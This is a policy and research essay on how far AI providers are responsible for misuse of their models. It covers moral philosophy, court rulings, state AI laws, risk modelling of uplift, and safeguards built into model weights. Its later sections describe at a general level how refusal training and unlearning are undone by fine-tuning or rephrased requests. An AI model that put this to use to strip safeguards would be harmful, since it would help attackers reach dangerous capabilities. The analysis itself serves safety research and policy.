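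The dispute matters less to a provider than it seems to. Even if Foot and Rickless are right, allowing harm can be terribly wrong, as when parents don't feed their child. Warren Quinn thought the distinction between doing and allowing harm affects how hard an act is to justify, and that an unjustified killing and an unjustified letting die may be equally bad. So a provider that merely allowed an attack has more possible justifications, such as the burden of preventing it. If none applies, the provider could be as much at fault as if it had done the harm itself.

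The fact that somebody else would have supplied a tool doesn't by itself excuse the provider who did. Frances Howard-Snyder imagines an SS officer, Franz, who tortures a prisoner to death. If Franz had stayed home sick, his colleague Hans would have done the same thing at the same time. That doesn't make what Franz did any less wrong. A provider's part in an attack is much smaller than Franz's part in the torture, but the same principle applies.

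### Supplying a tool

Most of what AI providers do is unlike removing a rock from the path of Foot's cart. The cart is already rolling, but there is usually no attack under way when a developer releases a model, and the model gives an attacker something he didn't have. If his ignorance counts as an obstacle that the model removes, then teachers and hardware shops also remove obstacles, and the category covers nearly everything. A tool also does harm only if someone decides to misuse it, whereas the cart involves no such decision.

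"Enabling condition" is broader than Foot's "enabling" because it includes tools. Her conclusion that enablers only allow harm is about people who remove barriers, so it doesn't automatically apply to people who supply tools.

A single provider can be involved in the same attack in several of the ways Foot distinguished. If an engineer switches off a filter that was blocking the attacker, that is enabling in her sense. If the company never built a filter, it forbore to prevent the attack. And if the company's hosted model repeatedly helps the attacker when he gets stuck, it keeps going an attack that would otherwise have stopped. That looks like sustaining, which Foot counted as doing harm, although nobody at the company may know about the attack.

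The developer of a downloaded model can't sustain an attack in this way, because its part was over before the attack began. This seems, uncomfortably, to treat a developer that gave up control of its model more leniently than one that kept it. But giving up control was also a choice, and we can blame the developer for publishing the weights if it knew at the time that the model was dangerous.

### What people think an enabler owes

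Philosophers disagree about the rock. In *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, Barry, Lindauer and Øverland suspected that this was because philosophers were trying to fit three categories into two. Barry and Øverland had already proposed a definition of the extra category, enabling. A person who *does* harm performs an action that is relevant to it, and a complete causal process runs from that action to the harm. A person who *enables* harm performs a relevant action, but the causal process is incomplete. A person who *allows* harm meets neither condition. It isn't clear what this implies for AI providers, because that depends on the disputed question of whether a causal process is still complete when it passes through another person's decision.

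To find out how other people classify the cases, the researchers recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read one short story about John, who has something to do with a cart that injures Tom:

- **Push:** John pushes the cart down the hill.
- **Stayback:** John doesn't put a rock in the cart's way.
- **Remove:** John takes away a rock that would have stopped the cart.
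- **Interpose:** John puts down a rock that stops Tom from getting out of the way.

Every story had two versions. In the culpable version, John knows that Tom will get hurt and could avoid it without any real sacrifice. In the innocent version, he doesn't know and nobody could expect him to. Each of the three experiments had 240 participants, with 30 reading each version of each story. In one experiment, participants had to call the story either "doing harm" or "allowing harm". In another, they could also choose "enabling harm". In the remaining experiment, they rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that John should compensate Tom.

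| Story | John | "Allowing", with two options | "Enabling", with three options | Should compensate (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | culpable | 17% | 13% | 6.17 |
| Push | innocent | 43% | 53% | 4.87 |
| Stayback | culpable | 90% | 20% | 4.27 |
| Stayback | innocent | 93% | 17% | 2.63 |
| Remove | culpable | 37% | 37% | 5.87 |
| Remove | innocent | 80% | 63% | 2.50 |
| Interpose | culpable | 40% | 53% | 6.00 |
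| Interpose | innocent | 60% | 77% | 2.60 |

When participants had only two options, their answers to Remove and Interpose fell between those for Push and Stayback. When they could also choose "enabling", it became the most common answer for both Remove and Interpose. Barry and colleagues conclude that people draw a three-way distinction and that philosophers should too.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. In the culpable version of Remove, only one more participant out of 30 chose "enabling" than "doing". A bigger problem is that over half the participants called the innocent version of Push "enabling", although John pushes the cart himself and philosophers agree that this is doing harm. Perhaps some people use "enabling" to mean that someone contributed to a harm without being at fault. If so, a provider that says it "only enabled" an attack is claiming to be innocent without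 giving a reason.

The compensation ratings show a clearer pattern. When John was culpable, participants thought he owed about as much for enabling the harm by removing or placing a rock as for pushing the cart, and much more than for standing by. When he was innocent, they thought he owed about as little for enabling it as for standing by.

This suggests that a provider's responsibility depends a lot on what it knew and how easily it could have prevented the harm. The experiment can't show which matters more, because John either knows and can easily avoid the harm, or doesn't know at all. Real providers are in between. They know that some user will attack but not which one, and their precautions cost money and annoy honest customers. In the stories, nobody except John makes a choice that leads to the injury, so we also can't tell how much less participants would have asked of John if someone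 else had deliberately aimed the cart at Tom.

### When American courts hold a provider liable

Secondary liability is legal responsibility for a wrong that someone else committed. Two US Supreme Court rulings show that the court is reluctant to impose it on companies that provide a general service.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed by an Islamic State gunman in an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook. The family argued that the companies had aided terrorism because they knew the group was using their platforms and did too little to remove it. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had not consciously and culpably taken part in the attack. It compared their platforms to mobile phones and email, which criminals also use. But the court left room for cases in which a company supplies something so dangerous that selling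 it to a terrorist group could count as aiding an attack. An AI model that gave real help with a biological weapon would be closer to that exception than a social network is.

In *Cox v. Sony*, record companies sued Cox, an internet provider, because its subscribers were sharing copyrighted music illegally. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* reports that Cox received at least 163,148 notices of infringement in two years and cut off 32 subscribers for it. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion. An appeals court threw out one of the two grounds for the verdict but upheld the other, because Cox had continued to serve customers it knew were infringing.

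The Supreme Court reversed that decision by nine votes to none on 25 March 2026 (SCOTUSblog, *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*). Cox could be liable for contributory infringement only if it intended the infringement; knowing about it wasn't enough. A court can find that intent only if the company induced the infringement or tailored its service to it (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers*, 2026), and Cox had done neither.

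The justices agreed on the result but not the rule. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, wrote a separate opinion. AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026), a summary by an association of intellectual-property lawyers, reports that she wanted to keep the older test of material contribution and leave room for other kinds of secondary liability.

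If courts applied the majority's rule to AI misuse, the provider of a general chatbot would usually escape liability, even if it knew that some users were criminals. Someone who fine-tuned a model to attack hospitals would be much more likely to be held liable, because he tailored it to the crime. But *Cox* interprets copyright law. Families suing over deaths in a hospital would probably argue that the provider was negligent or that its product was defective, and those claims don't normally require intent. A model also writes its answers itself, whereas Cox carried files that other people had made.

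The ruling also leaves open whether Cox was in a good position to reduce piracy. In one way it was, because it had the notices and could disconnect the accounts. But disconnecting an account cuts off everyone in the house because one person shared some songs. PBS News' *Supreme Court sides with Cox in copyright battle with record labels* reported that the record companies said Cox had knowingly facilitated theft, while Cox praised the court for recognising that internet providers "are not copyright police". Neither statement settles whether disconnection would have been a sensible safeguard.

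### What the new AI laws count as a contribution

State lawmakers have taken a different approach with the most capable models. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, sets out how it defines this. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work on a model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to about a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do one of these things:

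- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be a crime if a human did it, with no meaningful human intervention;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition covers the risk that someone will build a biological weapon with a model's help, even though that person chooses freely to do so. For cyberattacks, however, human intervention can exclude the harm. If the hospital attacker follows a chatbot's advice but does the work himself, his attack seems to fall outside the definition however many patients die. It could fall inside if he leaves an agent to carry out the attack alone.

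SB 53 also has three exclusions: information from a model that the public can already get elsewhere in a substantially similar form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm that a model causes together with other software if the model did not materially contribute. The first exclusion resembles the excuse that an attacker could have found the same information in a library. That reasoning makes more sense here than as a defense against blame, because the law is about which risks a developer should spend effort on, and withholding public information prevents very little harm.

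New York's RAISE Act was originally closer to the provider's defence. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered harm that a developer had "materially enabled", but it set extra conditions for harm by an intervening human actor. Among other conditions, the developer's actions had to be a "substantial factor" in the harm, and the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of those actions. The developer was therefore not responsible for harm that an attacker chose to cause, unless the developer should have foreseen it.

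The word "probable" could have been very hard to apply. An attack is a very improbable consequence of giving a model to any one person, but it may be close to certain once a hundred million people have it. A court would have had to decide which probability to use.

Governor Hochul's amendments removed this language. Hochul signed the final text in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Gluck finds that it defines catastrophic risk exactly as California does.

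The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives with a text dated 22 July, also uses the phrase "materially contribute". It adds cyber weapons to the list, so help for a human hacker could count. It refers to assistance "that is not publicly available" rather than expert-level help. Information counts as public only if people can get it from something other than a foundation model, the bill's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore couldn't excuse its own model by showing that a competitor's foundation model provides the same information.

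| Text | Connection between developer and harm | Effect of a human attacker's choice |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | "materially contribute" | None for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks count only without meaningful human intervention |
| New York, RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | "materially enabled" | Breaks the link unless the developer's part was substantial and the harm was a probable consequence, among other conditions |
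| New York, RAISE Act as signed | Same as California | Same as California |
| Congress, FRONTIER Act as introduced | "materially contribute" | None for the same weapons or for cyber weapons |

The California and New York laws use "materially contribute" to define which dangers a developer has to prepare for, not to assign blame after a disaster. Neither law makes a developer compensate victims of an attack. Each state's attorney general can seek penalties from a large developer that fails to publish its plan, follow it or report incidents. The maximum is $1 million per violation in California. In New York, it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Private citizens can't sue under New York's Act.

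### Who is to blame and who can prevent the harm

A provider that is not responsible for an attack may still have had a duty to guard against it, so the last step in the provider's defence, from no responsibility to no duty, doesn't follow. Blame depends on what people knew and intended, but the choice of where to put a safeguard depends on who can stop the next attack and what drawbacks that would have.

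The party best placed to prevent a harm may have done nothing wrong. A terrorist who orders DNA from a manufacturer will lie about why he wants it, and nobody would blame the company for believing a convincing lie. But unlike a chatbot provider, the company sees the order before any DNA is made. A hospital hit by a cyberattack is an even clearer case, because it is the victim and also the only party that can keep backups of its patients' records where the attacker can't reach them.

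Safeguards can't always be placed with those who are to blame for a harm. The attacker is the most to blame, but no safeguard can depend on his cooperation. A developer that recklessly published a dangerous model may also deserve a lot of blame, but it can't recall the copies, so any new safeguard has to go somewhere else.

If it seems unfair to make blameless people operate a safeguard, someone else can pay for it. New York charges large frontier developers for the cost of running its register of developers. A government could similarly require DNA manufacturers to screen their orders and make other companies share the cost.

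Blame and prevention do affect each other. A company that might have to pay damages has a reason to take precautions, so lawmakers sometimes impose liability on whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply. Being able to prevent a harm can also make someone blameworthy for not doing so. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett thought it was a muddle to treat "I could have prevented it, but I did not" as anything like "I had nothing to do with it". A DNA manufacturer that has never screened an order may have a good excuse while nobody knows how. It loses that excuse once it learns that a cheap check would catch a dangerous order, just as John has no excuse when he knows that Tom is at the bottom of the hill.

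## How much one tool adds to the danger

A filter that blocks a model's dangerous answers can prevent only the harm that those answers would have added. If an attacker would have done just as well with a search engine, the filter prevents no harm, even if it blocks every dangerous answer. A tool's **uplift** is the increase in an actor's chance of causing harm, or in the harm caused, compared with what the actor could do without the tool. Measuring uplift requires first deciding what the actor would use instead.

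### The choice of baseline

One possible baseline for measuring the danger a model adds is a world with no AI, where the actor has books, websites and perhaps a knowledgeable friend. Another is today's world, where someone who can't use one model turns to the next-best one. The same model can add a lot of danger compared with no AI and almost none compared with the next-best model.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the levels of dangerous capability at which AI companies promise stronger safeguards. OpenAI's threshold for help with known biological and chemical weapons compares a model with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. But OpenAI also considers other developers' behaviour, under a concept it calls "marginal risk". *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses the same phrase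 for the risk that AI adds compared with no AI. So anyone who reads that a model's marginal risk is low has to check what the comparison was.

The FRONTIER Act bill comes down close to the no-AI baseline, since it doesn't let a developer point to a competitor's model.

### The risk equation

For a given kind of attack, Murray and colleagues calculate risk by multiplying four factors:

expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

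An attempt succeeds only if every necessary step does, so its chance of success is also a product of the chance that the first step works, the chance that the second works once the first has, and so on.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that five people each attempt a three-step attack twice a year, and that the steps have success probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. On average, they would succeed 10 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.1 times a year, or once every ten years. A company then releases a model that helps with the second step.

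| What the attackers have | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A freely available model | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.175 |
| The company's new model | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| A model that makes step 2 certain | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Compared with no AI, the new model doubles the number of successful attacks, adding 0.1 a year. If attackers can already use the free model, the new one adds only 0.025 a year, or one extra success every forty years. Expected harm is the number of added successes multiplied by the harm per success, so an attack that would kill 10,000 people still adds 250 expected deaths a year at the lower figure.

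The bottom row shows how the other steps limit what a model can do. Even if the model made the second step certain to succeed, there would be only 0.5 successes a year, because most attempts would still fail at the first or third step. For the same reason, a defence at one step can make up for a model's help at another. Halving the probability of the third step would bring the total with the new model back down to 0.1.

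The added danger could exceed this ceiling. A model that doubled the odds of getting through both the second and third steps would add far more danger than one that helped with the second alone. An easier attack may also attract more people, and if five more tried, every figure in the last column would double. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they leave this effect out. They estimate the number of actors separately from the probability of success, although they expect more people to try as success becomes more likely.

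A step may also have more than one route through it. Suppose the third step has two independent routes that each work with probability 0.1, and an attacker can try both. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19, which nearly doubles the total chance of success. Anterola and colleagues warn that models of biological attacks understate the risk if they treat a step with several routes as a single obstacle.

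### Estimating the real numbers

Nobody has good records of how many attackers fail at each step, or of how much AI helped them. Murray and colleagues, most of whom work at the safety organisation SaferAI, fill the gaps with structured guesses. They pick a scenario by combining a type of attacker, a target and a method. They then break it into steps and estimate each factor for attackers without AI, using past incidents where they can. To estimate the effect of AI, they use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. For example, an expert might estimate how likely a criminal group would be to develop a piece of malware if a given task were the hardest one its AI could solve.

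Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence that the true value lies within that range. The experts then discuss and revise their answers. A computer draws a value for each factor from the experts' ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. This procedure, called Monte Carlo simulation, produces a spread of possible totals.

To test their reviewers, the researchers gave one cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, having falsified three of them and the reasons given for those three. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert and three false numbers, and spotting a wrong figure about past attacks is easier than predicting what a future model will do.

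*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state. In seven of them, the best AI of October 2025 raised expected yearly losses compared with no AI. In some scenarios the increase came mostly from additional attackers, and in others mostly from a higher chance of success or greater damage.

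Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small companies. Nine of the 43 experts the researchers approached agreed to take part. For all nine scenarios, the researchers asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five different experts. In the ransomware scenario, the humans predicted much larger increases in risk than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The two groups gave similar probabilities, but the simulated experts estimated far fewer attackers and attempts and much smaller losses. If the humans were right, the results for the other eight scenarios are probably too low, but there is no record of actual AI-assisted losses to check the estimates against.

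The two scenarios in which AI seemed to reduce the risk, espionage and ransomware against large companies, are doubtful for another reason. The simulated experts argued that current tools could mislead or slow skilled attackers, but they also gave much narrower ranges than those in the no-AI estimates. Cutting off a range's long tail of very high losses lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same, so part of the reduction came from the method. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

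This problem with tails is worse for catastrophes, where a few very rare events could cause most of the harm. The method's designers think it probably underestimates the total harm in such cases and recommend modelling extreme events separately. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) found no consensus on the best current method. They point out that engineers can list most of the ways a reactor or an aircraft fails, but a general-purpose AI system has no such bounded list.

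Even so, the exercise helps people find where they disagree. If one person calls a model "dangerous" and another calls it "fairly safe", they may agree about every step and disagree only about how many criminals would bother to use it.

### How the release affects the estimate

The cyber study assumes that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities, either by bypassing a hosted model's safeguards or by modifying an open-weight model. That assumption makes sense for measuring what a model could add, but a company can't use it to work out how much safer a restricted release would be. Anterola and colleagues therefore multiply the additional harm by a number that depends on how the model is released. The number is 1 for a public API, less than 1 for restricted access, and can be more than 1 for open weights.

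If a model about as capable at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos Preview of April 2026 were available through a public API, it would add an estimated $68 billion a year to global losses from cybercrime. By the same estimate, a company would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public API gives them to keep the addition below $1 billion. The 1.5% figure is a target for auditors to test, since nobody has shown that any real system of identity checks and monitoring achieves it.

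The $68 billion figure rests mostly on assumptions. It starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, though the actual cost could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and the researchers chose the other inputs themselves. If cybercrime costs $100 billion a year, the added cost would be about $13.6 billion. It would fall below $1 billion only if the researchers had also overestimated the effect of AI about fourteenfold. That is possible, because they haven't measured that effect. They also assume that AI doesn't help defenders at all.

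Nearly three-quarters of the total comes from common crimes such as phishing, so the figure is little help in judging the risk of catastrophes. The $1 billion threshold comes from California's SB 53, which applies it to a single incident, while the estimate adds up a year of mostly small incidents. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this and use the threshold only as a rough reference. Their more lasting contribution is to separate what a model can do from how many attackers can get it to do so, because a company can change that number without retraining the model.

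### A trial in a laboratory

Anterola and colleagues don't give a figure for biological weapons. Researchers can check their estimates for cybercrime against records, but there have been practically no successful sophisticated biological attacks in modern times. Anterola and colleagues expect steps that depend on materials and practical skill to limit what a chatbot adds for now, much as the third step did in the example. They also think laboratory automation and biological design software are weakening that limit.

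*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI helps beginners with practical laboratory work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The study randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

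The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.759).

But nine successes are too few to show that AI made no difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it, but the tasks were much harder than they expected. With so few people finishing, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

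There were signs of a smaller benefit. Participants with AI did better in four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of those without it (p = 0.059). When the researchers divided the later tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Because so few people had finished, they added an analysis that combined the tasks, and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI reducing success by about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

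AI helped with some tasks more than others, so multiplying 1.42 by itself for each step of an attack would be a mistake. The same analysis gives a ratio of 1.32 for the three core tasks together, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. In the cloning task, which involves assembling pieces of DNA, the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials.

Better models or more skilled users might produce a stronger result. The participants used models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case for the most advanced AI. Experts can correct wrong answers that beginners may not notice. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. On the other hand, the researchers provided a working laboratory and materials that an attacker would have to obtain, and nobody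 had to carry out the whole process.

Anthropic's own trials give higher ratios. Anterola and colleagues report that people's protocols scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Claude Opus 4.5. These trials were small and reported without uncertainty intervals, and a better protocol doesn't show that someone could complete the experiment.

The laboratory trial helps estimate one factor in the risk equation, the probability of success at certain steps. It doesn't measure how many people would try. Participants could switch freely between three companies' models, so the trial measured the models' combined effect compared with no AI. Removing one of them could have almost no effect even if the combined effect were large.

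### How long a tool stays hard to replace

The danger a new model adds depends partly on when rival models are released. In the invented example, the new model adds 0.1 successes a year while attackers have no other AI that helps. Once the free model appears, this falls to 0.025 a year. Over its first year, the new model therefore adds 0.1 successes if the free model takes a year to appear, about 0.063 if it takes six months, and about 0.044 if it takes three.

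Among hosted models, a lead can be very short. One test of hacking ability asks an AI agent to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. In the results that Anterola and colleagues collected, no model from before April 2026 had completed it. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, succeeded in six attempts out of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out sixteen days later and succeeded in two out of ten. Ten attempts are too few to say how far apart the two models were, but Anthropic was the only company with a published success for just those sixteen days.

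A person whom both companies turn away has to wait longer, until somebody releases an open-weight model that can do the same. This delay is the one that matters for safeguards on a hosted model, because those safeguards don't apply to downloaded models. The delay may also be shorter for well-funded attackers. In the network test, models did better with larger computing budgets, with no sign of levelling off, so a well-funded attacker might be able to do with a weaker model what a poorer one can't.

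Benchmark scores also go out of date quickly. The cyber study treated a model that could solve every task in Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, as a future possibility, because the best score it used was 55%. By July 2026, the top score was about 93%, according to Anterola and colleagues, though scores on the study's other benchmark, which uses real software flaws, were still low. An estimate of what one model adds to the danger can therefore be out of date within months, because attackers have better alternatives and the model is no longer the best.

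Delay is useful even if a free model is certain to arrive. It prevents some attacks in the meantime and gives defenders time to work on the other steps. If they used six months to halve the probability that the third step succeeds, the benefit would last after the free model came out.

### Many providers, each with a small effect

The next-best baseline can miss the danger that several models add together. Suppose five companies offer equally capable models, any one of which raises the second step in the example to 0.4. If one company withdraws its model, attackers use another and succeed just as often. Each company can therefore truthfully say that its model adds nothing, even though the five models together have doubled the number of successes, from 0.1 to 0.2.

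The same thing can happen gradually. Suppose five releases each raise the second step by 0.04, and every company has promised stronger safeguards if its model adds more than 0.03 successes a year to what is already available. Each release adds only 0.02, so none triggers the safeguards, but the total still reaches 0.2. If the companies measured against a fixed no-AI baseline, the second release would have triggered them, because by then AI would have added 0.04.

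This is a strong objection to letting every company excuse itself by pointing to the others, but it doesn't show that one company could have prevented the harm alone. If four equally capable models are available, a company is right to say that withdrawing the fifth would achieve very little. A legislature that can set a rule for all five should instead compare a world where none of the models are protected with one where all of them are. In the example, that difference is 0.1 successes a year.

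The excuse also depends on the rivals being real substitutes. If four companies have effective filters and the fifth has none, an attacker can't go elsewhere, and the fifth company's model adds the full 0.1. So if the companies add filters one at a time, the first four don't measurably reduce the risk, and the fifth removes all of the added risk. To estimate its own effect, a company has to account for the safeguards its rivals actually have. And if its release pushes a competitor to release a similar model, it can't assume that model would have existed anyway.

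We could instead divide the total among the companies. Murray and colleagues divide an increase in risk among the factors behind it using the Shapley value, which averages what each factor adds over every order in which the factors could have arrived. For the five identical companies, this method assigns 0.02 to each. That might be a fair way to share the cost of a safeguard, but it doesn't predict what would happen if one company left the market.

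Some developers recognise the problem. Anthropic describes safety as "a collective action problem", and Google DeepMind says that its framework will protect society effectively only if other relevant organisations offer similar protection. Anterola and colleagues propose, as a common minimum, stronger safeguards for any model that can complete the 32-step network attack within a fixed computing budget. This rule would apply regardless of what rivals had released, so a model wouldn't be exempt just because similar ones were already available.

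Both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 would have triggered this rule. Under its own rules, OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as a high cyber risk and added safeguards. Mythos Preview did better on the test, but Anthropic's policy, as the researchers read it, had no formal cyber threshold for the model to cross.

A common minimum would still need someone to enforce it, and Anterola and colleagues say no existing body has that role. It would also come too late for models that people have already downloaded. In the example, once people have the free model on their computers, the hosted providers together can lower the total from 0.2 to no less than 0.175.

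## Safeguards built into the model

When someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own machines, they can simply leave out any of the developer's safeguards except those in the weights. The developer can train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests, or train it further until it seems to lose dangerous knowledge. It can also keep that knowledge out of the training text, or confine it to a part of the model that can be removed. The methods that act earlier in training have so far held up better when someone retrains the model, but they are also less selective, since a model that never learned any virology can't help virologists with their work.

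### Refusal training

To teach a model to refuse, a developer fine-tunes it on dangerous requests paired with refusals, and on ordinary requests paired with ordinary answers. The training adjusts the weights until a refusal is the most likely response to anything that resembles the dangerous requests, but it doesn't remove what the model learned earlier. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into how models work internally, describes the result as a "wrapper" around capabilities that are still there.

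Someone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards with more fine-tuning. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that several hundred steps or fewer are enough to undo the existing methods meant to resist this. A step is one adjustment of the weights after a batch of examples. Training on harmless text can also weaken safeguards by accident. Users without access to the weights can sometimes get past refusals by phrasing requests in ways the training didn't cover.

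A model trained to refuse dangerous questions may also refuse harmless ones that look similar, such as a student's question about how a virus enters a cell. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes a way to make refusals narrower. The developer trains the model on some dangerous questions followed by refusals, and on others followed by a special marker and then the dangerous answer. Nobody uses the marker once the model is deployed, so the model refuses dangerous questions but can still answer similar harmless ones. But this training teaches the model the dangerous answers, which makes the method a questionable choice for a model that anyone can download and retrain.

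### Unlearning

Unlearning is extra training meant to remove knowledge from a finished model. A well-known method, RMU, keeps the model's internal calculations the same on harmless text and pushes them towards a random pattern on dangerous text, so that the model can't answer sensibly about the dangerous material.

The treated model does badly on tests of dangerous knowledge, but the knowledge is usually hidden rather than gone. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports that training on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous capabilities of a model treated with RMU. It attributes this partly to one standard method leaving the weights at a point where small changes undo its effect. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known methods against an attacker who retrains the model on the removed subject.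 None prevented recovery once the attacker had tried enough training settings.

Some newer methods may do better. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a treated model with four billion parameters never reached the recovery mark in its retraining test. A version without the method's protection for related harmless knowledge reached it after 30 steps. But adding one worked example to the prompt raised the success rate of attacks on the more durable model from 1.5% to 15.8%. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), which also proposes a more durable method, warns developers not to treat unlearning as a complete guarantee.

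Unlearning can also worsen answers to harmless questions. According to the survey, a question that contains a word from the removed texts can trigger a poor answer. Developers can protect more of the neighbouring knowledge, but in the Orthogonal Boundary experiments this meant removing less of the dangerous knowledge.

Malicious fine-tuning is less of a threat to unlearning when a company keeps its model's weights private. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) found that none of the unlearning methods it tested, including its own, survived such fine-tuning. But many companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model through an API, and the company can then reapply the unlearning with little compute before the customer uses the result. It can't do this for a model that someone has downloaded.

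### Filtering the training text

Data filtering removes documents about a dangerous subject before training begins, so the model never learns it. Teaching the model that subject later takes more text and more computing than retraining a model that has been through unlearning, because the unlearned model still contains the knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues tested it by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. (A token is a word or part of a word.) One model saw all the text. For the others, the researchers removed biology that might be relevant to weapons, using a filter with up to two stages:

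1. A program searched each document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model had drawn up from 24,453 documents on dual-use biology. About 92% of documents passed and needed no further check.
2. A small classifier read the rest and picked out the ones to remove.

The strictest filter skipped the second stage and removed every document the blocklist caught, which was 8.4% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. A weaker filter did the same in the main phase but used the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 5.0% of documents. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

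To measure what the models had learned, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. A model can score 46% on the test by always picking the longest answer, compared with 25% by guessing at random. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could guess from the answers alone, which left 868. They also made a harder version, with 1,076 questions, in which the model never saw the possible answers side by side.

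On the harder version, the filtered models scored about the same as chance. On multiple choice, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles the processing of dangerous text. The researchers saw no loss of ability in subjects other than biology.

They then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out, across 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after training. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

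The protection is modest in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run a hundred steps can easily run thousands. They think the attacker's main difficulty may be finding good text to train on. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and text about real weapons should be harder to get. That difficulty would stop an amateur more easily than a state laboratory, and a single team that succeeds can upload the retrained model for everyone else.

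Even without retraining, a filtered model can use information supplied in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and gave the models the relevant paper's summary with each question. The filtered models did well because the summaries contained the answers. Circuit breaking prevented this, and models with both safeguards resisted more kinds of attack than models with either one. But no combination resisted fine-tuning followed by questions with the answer supplied. How much this matters depends on the user, since someone who can find the right paper could often read it without the model, but a beginner might not understand it.

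O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information about dangerous biology to the training text, on the theory that this would make a model harder to retrain than leaving the subject out. It didn't work, and the false documents often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that biology-themed text, even when false, helped the models guess.

### How precisely a filter can cut

Filtering whole documents out of the training data removes harmless text along with the harmful text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They couldn't afford to train models large enough to have measurable dangerous abilities, so they removed medical content as a stand-in and tested whether the models kept their knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject.

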